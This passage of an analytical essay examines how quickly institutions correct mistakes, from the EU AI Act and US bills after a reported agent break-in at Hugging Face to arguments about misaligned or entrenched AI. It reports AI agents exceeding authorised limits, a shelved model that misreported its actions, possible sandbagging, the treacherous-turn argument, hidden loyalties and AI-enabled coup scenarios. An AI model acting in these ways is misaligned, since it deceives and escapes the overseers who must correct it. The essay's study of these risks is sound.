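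The agency chose most of these cases because somebody had ignored a warning, so they show how long correction can take but don't establish a typical time. They still help show when the delay occurred. British officials knew a good deal about the dangers of asbestos by 1930 and had rules by 1931, but most of the century's delay came after that.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a common example of slow AI legislation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force just over 39 months later, in August 2024. A commentator in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita calls this fairly quick for politics but an era in the digital world. He compares the Act to traffic rules for horse-drawn carts adopted when cars had long been on the roads.

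The comparison is too harsh, because legislators changed the text as the technology changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the nineteenth month, and a week later the member states' governments agreed their position on the original proposal. The European Parliament took until June 2023 to agree its position, which added duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models that autumn, but negotiators reached a deal in December. Formal votes, legal editing and publication took nearly eight more months. The 2021 text had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so the carts-and-cars complaint would fit better if the EU had passed that text quickly.

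The 39 months cover only the decision. The Act's first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for welfare benefits, were due to apply that same month, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). December 2027 is almost 80 months after the proposal, about twice as long as the decision took.

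The postponement went through quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Legislators could agree on a delay in eight months partly because the technical standards were late and because nobody had to build anything. Satariano and Kang, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, count the enforcement delays among Europe's difficulties in keeping up with AI. They are a difficulty, but the companies affected would describe the postponement as a fast correction of unrealistic deadlines.

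Some member states are adding their own penalties. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, Italy published a decree on 15 September 2026, effective fifteen days later, that introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems.

The Act is an imperfect test of error correction, because the Commission wanted to prevent harms as well as repair them, and there is no single mistake from which to measure the delay. The American response to the Hugging Face break-in has a clearer starting point.

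### The United States after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Before the break-in, developers had been testing capable agents without reliable containment, and no federal law required them to do better. Nobody knows exactly when this underlying mistake began, so counting from the break-in somewhat understates how long correction takes.

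The early stages went fast, and Congress had a bipartisan bill less than two weeks after the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems.

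However, the bill might not have covered the break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Sponsors can amend a bill, and work on this one probably began before all the facts were known. But if Congress passed it unchanged, the bill could go through the stages of decision and enforcement without correcting the mistake that prompted it.

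The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the most powerful models, shows how Congress can lose time before any vote. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of a larger AI package on 4 June, before the break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the package, as a single bill, might have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it up. Eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

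The US Senate can pass a bill without the usual steps if no senator objects, a procedure called unanimous consent. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican, sought it for a bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first and proposed a committee to study it, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay. Both had a point, since a vague mandate could cover medical software, as Paul feared, and a study could easily take a year. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. Negotiations between the parties had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan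 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The House then had only the week of 14 September for legislation before a break that lasted until after the election, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026) reported that Republican leaders had cancelled nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign. An approaching election is supposed to make politicians responsive, and this one did make them talk about AI, but it also left them fewer days to pass laws.

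Electoral rivalry also blocked a modest bill that the House had passed by 417 votes to 3. The bill would have made state regulators consider charging data centres for the grid upgrades they need. In the Senate it got 57 votes and needed 60. Democrats objected that the standard was optional, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reported, and they also knew that passing the bill would help its Republican sponsor in a close race in Ohio. The bill failed at the stage of decision even though nearly everyone accepted that there was a problem.

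During the October recess, the executive branch did more than Congress. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in the month the head of President Trump's new task force on AI promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days. By 15 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on recent security incidents. On 16 October three agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. These practices addressed the actual weakness more directly than the Kill Switch Act did, but they were voluntary.

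Congress returned on 9 November. By 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. If the bill passes and the president signs it on 3 January 2027, the last day of the old Congress, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules. Companies would then face no binding rules until April, nearly nine months after the break-in, and few observers expect even that timetable to be met. Some estimates put the doubling time of AI systems' time horizons at about four months. At that rate, the horizons would double twice between the break-in and April.

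### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll reported in IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This may look like the electorate correcting a mistake within four months of the break-in.

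The exit poll is weak evidence for that reading because its question combined AI with data centres, and many people who dislike data centres are worried about their electricity bills, not about rogue agents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, points to an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth of eleven. These results are compatible with the exit poll, since a voter can have several major concerns but only one top concern. However, politicians tend to spend their limited time on the top ones. According to MeriTalk, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the exit poll called the subject crucial or major.

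The new majority takes office in January 2027 and cannot pass laws alone. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republicans in the House. President Trump holds the veto until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding rules on AI safety. A law that had to wait for his successor would come at least thirty months after the break-in.

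A veto is not certain. The National Law Review (2026) suggests that the poor Republican result could lead the administration to compromise, and says that measures with support in both parties, such as child safety rules and limits on chip exports, are likely to have the best chances. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. This was still the old Senate, and the narrower data-centre bill had failed only six weeks earlier. The two bills differ too much to credit the election with the change, but the vote shows that the old Senate could find 60 votes on the subject.

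Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues note that some future committee chairs lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. That could make the bill stronger but harder to pass.

The majority immediately gains the power to investigate. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains that committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and that Congress can attach conditions to agency budgets, all without a new AI law. Even before taking over, Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. These powers mostly speed up noticing and acceptance. They could shorten the next correction more than this one, because the facts of the Hugging Face break-in are already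 fairly well known.

### Fast corrections

Legislatures have sometimes needed much less than six months to pass a decent law, although the commentator in Rzeczpospolita writes that even a single national parliament cannot do so in that time.

The clearest case is South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members, then 151 of 300, demands it. Members climbed fences to get past the police, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end it. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at around 4:30 a.m., six hours after declaring it. Replacing him took longer. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters chose a successor in June.

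In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a package of about $2.2 trillion to support people and businesses during the pandemic. Senate Republicans introduced their version on 19 March. The Senate approved the final bill by 96 votes to 0 on 25 March, and two days later the House passed it and President Trump signed it. The first payments reached bank accounts around 11 April, 23 days after the bill was introduced. Because the Act responded to an emergency, it is better evidence of how fast Congress can legislate than of how fast it corrects its mistakes. The haste also led to errors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Treasury had sent nearly $1.4 billion to about 1.1 million dead people by the end of April.

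The most recent case concerns the data centres that run AI. In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on them and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, which opposes the centres, that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the result is less national than the number of states suggests.

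Those votes also have limits. Some of the measures last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A company can build elsewhere, and the restrictions don't apply to the models it trains there. In Kansas, voters adopted a ten-year ban on data centres that use large amounts of water, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The local council therefore can't lift the ban if it turns out to be a mistake.

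In all three cases people could see the harm for themselves. Koreans watched on live television as soldiers entered their parliament, Americans saw shops and workplaces close, and residents opened their electricity bills. Those who acted already had the power to do so. The Korean constitution contained the rule on martial law, Congress could spend money, and the local voters had a legal right to put measures on the ballot or vote on those their councils proposed.

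Stopping something is usually easier than building something, and this helped in South Korea and in the local votes. The CARES Act is a partial exception, because the government had to deliver money to well over a hundred million people. It did this quickly because the tax authority already had bank details for many of them. Those without details on file often waited longer. The Act also had very few opponents, because it gave something to almost everyone and took nothing directly from any organised group. A law that imposes costs on some of the world's richest companies doesn't have that advantage.

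The executive branch can also act fast, sometimes too fast for scrutiny. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a company sued, and by the end of the month the Commerce Department had withdrawn the controls. The government reversed itself within weeks, whether the mistake was imposing the controls or withdrawing them. The episode also shows that an American administration could take a leading model off the market without a new law.

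The Hugging Face break-in lacked some of these advantages. It was public within days, but few voters could point to anything they had lost. No agency had a clear duty to check whether a company's internal tests were contained. A pause in training would have been a simple remedy, since it only requires stopping something, and OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models on 25 September, after disclosures of further incidents. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI can end it whenever it chooses. A lasting remedy needs inspectors who understand such tests, and an agency would have to find and train them.

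### Signatures and slow routes

A correction can be signed into law and then delayed or replaced before it takes effect. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024, which commentators described as the first of its kind in the United States. Legislators then postponed its start to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before that date, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original law's duties never applied to anyone. Critics of that law can fairly call the replacement a correction, but it has not taken effect either.

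Other states have had shorter gaps. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most powerful models, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed a law against discrimination by AI in hiring and other employment decisions in August 2024, and it took effect seventeen months later, in January 2026. In both states, at least a year separates the signature from the earliest date on which officials can enforce the law.

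Correction doesn't have to wait for a comprehensive federal law, which the United States may not pass until 2029 or later. New York's duties begin the same week that the new Congress first sits. Congress can also attach a measure to a bill that it has to pass anyway, such as the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to use the defence bill to carry three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The three bills were still not law, and this route isn't reliable, since lobbyists had a similar measure removed the year before.

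Courts can be slow too. Families, school districts and states have been suing social media companies over harm to children since 2022, in a large group of cases. It took until August 2026, eight days after a trial had opened, for Meta to agree to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its platforms for teenagers, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those four years are longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act. A judge can issue an emergency injunction within days, but only after finding that the defendant is probably breaking an existing law.

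Politicians can also remove a way of correcting mistakes. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry's complaint that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow is serious. But a single national rule leaves only Congress to correct any mistake in it, and a Senate filibuster can block the correction.

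The FTC's investigation was the quickest official response to the Hugging Face break-in that had legal force, and it produced subpoenas within about three months. The investigation relies on consumer protection law, which lets the FTC punish a company for misleading customers about its safeguards. It is much less clear that the FTC could make a company contain its agents during a private test.

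## Whether misaligned systems and fixed AI values can be undone

Britain took a century to ban asbestos, but the ban still worked because asbestos cannot interfere with regulation. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, might become capable enough to stop people from changing it. Values that people deliberately build into AI could also become permanent, even without resistance from the system, if governments and companies came to depend on them and lost the ability to change them.

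### Why there might be no second try

Bostrom made the general case against trial and error in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before *Superintelligence*. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a danger existential if it could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

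People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars because these happened many times, and the survivors changed their rules and habits. After an existential disaster, nobody is left in a position to do that. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee such disasters and pay to prevent them before any has happened. One of his examples is a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

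In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" to describe how a misaligned system could get through testing undetected. Suppose a system has aims its developers would reject, and can work out that they would retrain or delete it if they knew. Whatever its aims, the system serves them best by behaving well for the time being. It passes its safety tests, people give it more access because of its good record, and its behaviour changes only when they can no longer stop it.

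In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute begin their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into code, and nobody can reliably read its aims from the numbers. Many different aims would earn the same scores in training but lead to different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, though humans later invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

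Developers can correct an AI system only before it can overpower them, but their methods have to keep working after that point. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in flight. Even a probe that accepts new instructions can be lost for good. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty update that overwrote the data its antenna used to find Earth, and engineers could not send a correction.

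The argument has five steps.

1. Training gives a system aims that nobody intended, and tests fail to reveal them.
2. While the system is weak, it serves those aims best by behaving as its developers want.
3. Its abilities grow until it can prevent people from changing it or shutting it down.
4. Only then does its behaviour show the flaw.
5. People therefore notice the flaw when they can no longer correct it.

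Any correction must begin with noticing the problem, which happens at step 4, but correction is no longer possible from step 3 onward. Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would act too late, as would a dictator or the developer's own safety team. Faster institutions would therefore not solve the problem, because slow ones do not cause it.

### The case that flaws appear early

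Critics of the argument doubt that a flaw could stay hidden for so long. To conceal its aims, a system has to recognise when people are testing it, work out what they want to see, and sustain the deception over millions of conversations. It is unlikely to acquire all these skills at once. Less capable systems would try first and fail visibly, which would give developers examples to learn from. The Hugging Face break-in fits this view, since OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits and people found out within days.

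Developers also replace their models quickly. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, less than eight weeks after the break-in. By then, Congress had a bill but had not passed it into law. Developers can also interrupt training. OpenAI paused a large training run that summer and restarted it on 28 August under new safety requirements.

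Amodei adds a reason to expect visible flaws. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he questions the assumption that a system will single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal, because Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Such a model might misbehave in one situation and not in another, which would give testers something to find. Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals is irrelevant, since a superintelligence with a hundred goals has as much use for power as one with a single goal. He is probably right about the incentive, but his reply does not settle whether a system with many motivations would be consistent enough to keep a secret.

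The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, asks people to invest in safeguards but to "be empirical about both the risks and the efficacy of our methods". He fears that pursuing perfect safety would take away people's liberty. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the decisive evidence comes too late to use. Bostrom gives a precedent for acting without such evidence. Before the first atomic explosion, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but given what people knew at the time, the risk was real, and they could not have settled the question by trying. The physicists had a theory that let them calculate the answer beforehand, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a system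 will have.

Much of the dispute is about what a repair changes. When developers train a model not to lie, they may remove its tendency to lie, or only the lies that their tests can catch. Removing the tendency would make work on weak models useful practice for repairing stronger ones, but if only the detectable lies disappear, later models will look better and be no safer. Test scores could improve either way, so developers cannot tell from a good score alone which repair they have made.

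### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It had also improved by giving up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may be connected to the safety problems, because a model that learns to push past obstacles might treat limits on its authority as obstacles too.

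According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model produces better documents and is more efficient, but gives no results for the behaviour that had kept GPT-6.1 from being released. The release shows that OpenAI was satisfied, but not how much the model's honesty had improved.

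The episode supports the critics of the no-second-try argument. Tests revealed the flaw before any customer had the model, OpenAI could keep selling the previous version, and a replacement was ready in seven weeks. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, but OpenAI made this decision based on its own tests. The correction was fast because nobody outside the company had to act, but it also depended on the company being willing to give up a product launch while competing with rivals.

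GPT-6 Astra scored zero on OpenAI's test for exceeding its authority. Its successor behaved worse in this respect, although OpenAI may have used different tests. Further training can apparently undo a repair, so developers have to repeat the repair and the check with every model.

### Automated repair of known flaws

In August 2026, researchers connected with Anthropic tested whether AI could make such repairs itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten common failures, including deception, power-seeking, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score.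 It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model tells the truth in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the training method has closed half of the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that did nothing on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

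The best-scoring methods improved results on all ten failures on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also found that gains held when they tried methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and that nearly all results improved in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

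The agents also beat ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience. On the seven failures the researchers had made proposals for, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because each could learn from its results, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so part of its lead was probably luck.

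The last experiment matters most for the dispute about stronger systems. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. A weaker system can thus do much of the measurable work of aligning a somewhat stronger one. However, the gap in capability between these two models was small, and Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a very large one.

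Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need a benchmark to improve on, so the agents cannot fix a failure that nobody has discovered or that is too rare to measure. They add that some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, which would make experiments on them slow. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. They also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, and GPT-6.1 gives reason to doubt that such repairs always would.

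### What the two tests leave open

OpenAI's tests caught the flaws in the model it shelved, and the agents in the August study reduced failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Neither result is much evidence about a system that behaves well whenever people are watching but has other aims. Such a system would have passed OpenAI's tests and would have been scored as repaired in the August study. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI conceded that it would probably not notice if GPT-6 Astra deliberately did badly on a test.

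Researchers can study the problem by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of four teams found the aim. The fourth team, which did not find it, could converse with the model but had no access to its training data or internal numbers. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but less so for outside inspectors, who often lack it. The teams also knew there was something to look for, and the model was far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

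The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that ordinary flaws are easier to correct than the no-second-try argument might imply, but it barely affects the case the argument is about. How likely that case is remains a matter of judgement, but even a government that thinks it unlikely has to decide in advance how to handle it, because it could not correct a mistake later.

### How AI values could become entrenched

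A system that does exactly what its developers intended could still create a permanent problem if they intended the wrong thing. This would probably happen gradually.

A developer starts to set its models' values by writing down how they should behave. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. A fairly small group of employees decides, for example, when a model should refuse a request or how it should handle moral questions people disagree about. The principles are easy to change at this stage.

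Models help to train their successors. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges draft answers against written principles, and developers use its judgements as training material. If the model slightly misreads a principle, the next model may learn the misreading and pass it on. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to answer more consistently reinforced bad tendencies it already had.

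Next, institutions come to rely on the result. Imagine a national pension office that lets an AI system decide appeals, using principles that put consistency with past decisions above unusual personal circumstances. Appeals take two days instead of six months. The office lets most of its caseworkers go, and the tax authority connects its software to the system. Ten years later, replacing the system would mean reopening thousands of cases and training a new generation of caseworkers.

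Finally, people lose the practical ability to rewrite the system's principles. The pensions minister may still have the legal right to order a change, but nobody in the office knows what to alter, and the competing products all derive from the same few models. People may also stop wanting a change, because citizens who grew up with the system's decisions see them as normal. In the pension office, this happens without anyone seizing power, though a group that seized power with the help of AI could impose its values much faster.

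The pension system is irreversible only in practice. Voters have years to object, but each step looks reasonable at the time, so no single step is likely to decide an election.

### How long AI could preserve values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". Human institutions have never come close to this, because their founders die, new members bring new opinions, and each generation reinterprets the old texts. Some of these pressures don't apply to software, because people can copy it exactly.

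Exact copying depends on redundancy. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of an AI system, each made up of ten trillion bits, the ones and zeros of computer storage. Each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping every year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two copies. If p is the chance of a single flip, the probability of this is about 3p², or three in a trillion, which leaves about 30 wrong bits a year across the whole system. With five copies, the same bit has to flip in at least three, so the probability falls to about 10p³ and the archive can expect one wrong bit every 10,000 years. With seven copies, it can expect one in almost three billion years.

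These numbers are invented, but the pattern is real, and engineers use more efficient versions of the same technique in ordinary data storage. It works only if the copies fail independently, so the archive has to keep them far enough apart that one fire or flood cannot destroy them all. Engineers call the technique error correction, but it does the opposite of democratic error correction because it restores the original, including any moral mistake in it.

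An institution that stores its values still has to apply them to situations that the people who wrote them never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole AI systems that understand the values, which the institution could restart in their original state to judge new cases or check whether later systems had strayed. This would be simpler if AI systems kept their goals in a separate file, but today's models don't, and what they learn on a long task could change their aims along with their knowledge. Restarting them prevents that change but also erases what they learned.

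The argument depends on several demanding conditions. Someone must build AGI and reliably give it the intended values, which means solving the alignment problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the danger of misaligned AI but also makes deliberate lock-in more feasible. The institution must also survive global catastrophes and be strong enough to resist both outside rivals and its own members. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one supported by most of the world's economic and military power. Finally, its founders must want it to be permanent, or at least fail to provide for changes.

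The claim about storage is well founded, but the one about institutions is much more speculative. Its authors extend it to trillions of years because they see no technical obstacle. They argue that lock-in is possible but don't predict that anyone will choose it.

### Who can revise the principles today

The principles AI developers publish for their systems are far from locked in, because developers still revise them often. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023, replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026, and expects to keep revising it.

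But the power to revise them belongs to the companies, and voters can influence revisions only indirectly, through laws or public pressure. A new owner could rewrite good principles as easily as bad ones. Barak insists that a model's personality, however good, is "never a substitute for our democratic process". Revising a document also doesn't change the model until training succeeds. GPT-6.1 misreported its actions even though OpenAI did not want it to.

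### Signs that a flaw is still correctable

A flaw is easier to correct if developers can reproduce it on demand. OpenAI could test GPT-6.1 for unauthorised actions, retrain it and test it again. A flaw that has been seen once but can't be reproduced is more worrying, because developers can't tell whether their repair worked. The repair should also hold on tests not used in training, and after the next round of training.

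eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can do better on alignment tests while its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, becomes harder to monitor. When that happens, people understand less of what the model is doing, so developers should not take the better scores as proof that a flaw is gone.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours and restore the previous version, but it cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download. Correction also becomes less likely when a system influences decisions about its own replacement, for instance by grading its successor or advising the officials who choose between suppliers.

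The most useful evidence that an AI system's entrenched values can be changed is that someone has changed them recently. It should be possible to name the person or body that can rewrite the system's principles, and the last time they did so against the wishes of those who benefited from the old ones. A pension office that uses AI, for example, could keep a few hundred appeals a year for human caseworkers and occasionally run a rival system on old cases. Without such practice, the minister in charge might discover only during a scandal that she has no practical way to replace the system, even though she has the right to.

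## When a mistake disables the institutions that would correct it

On 23 March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Parliament could legally have taken this power back, but by mid-July, less than six months after Hitler became chancellor, his government had banned or broken up every party except its own, and no one remained who could propose a repeal. The act was due to expire after four years, but a one-party parliament renewed it in 1937.

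Most bad laws leave the means of repealing them intact. If a tax ruins thousands of businesses, their owners can still sue, protest and vote for someone who will abolish it. A mistake that takes away those options is worse than its immediate harm, because people can't correct it or the mistakes that follow.

AI could help disable the institutions that correct mistakes, either suddenly, through a seizure of power, or slowly, as governments come to need their citizens less. A government might also become unable to run its offices without an AI system it wants to change, or there might be nobody who can switch the system off.

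### Coups without soldiers

A coup fails if enough people refuse to carry it out. South Korea's martial law lasted six hours in December 2024 because members of the National Assembly got into the chamber and voted it down. President Yoon had sent soldiers and police to prevent this, and the Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could vote partly because they carried out their orders half-heartedly.

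Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace such people. A head of state could fill ministries and armed forces with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that governments later buy, and those systems might pass it on when they help train their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons before anyone else has comparable AI.

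A takeover by a head of state might begin with reasonable decisions. A defence ministry buys autonomous drones because its rivals have them, and planning software because it is cheaper than staff. It sets both to follow the chain of command, which is headed by the president. Officers who might have objected to an illegal order retire, and the ministry does not replace them. One night the president sends the drones to surround parliament, the courts and the television stations. Members of parliament cannot persuade the drones to let them through, and if civil servants go on strike the next morning, software keeps the offices running.

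The last stage could take hours, as it does in most coups, but the decision that made it possible might come years earlier. Until somebody abuses the systems, a legislature can order the ministry to change them. There may therefore be a long time to correct the mistake, but nobody can predict when it will end.

Davidson thinks the preparations could also become much faster. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, he gave a personal estimate of about 50% for an intelligence explosion within five years, and thought it could compress ten years of progress into one. He thought it roughly 50–50 whether bottlenecks would stop the process. He worries most about progress in software, because it needs no new buildings. With no construction for opponents to see, a company could improve its algorithms for months without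 outsiders noticing.

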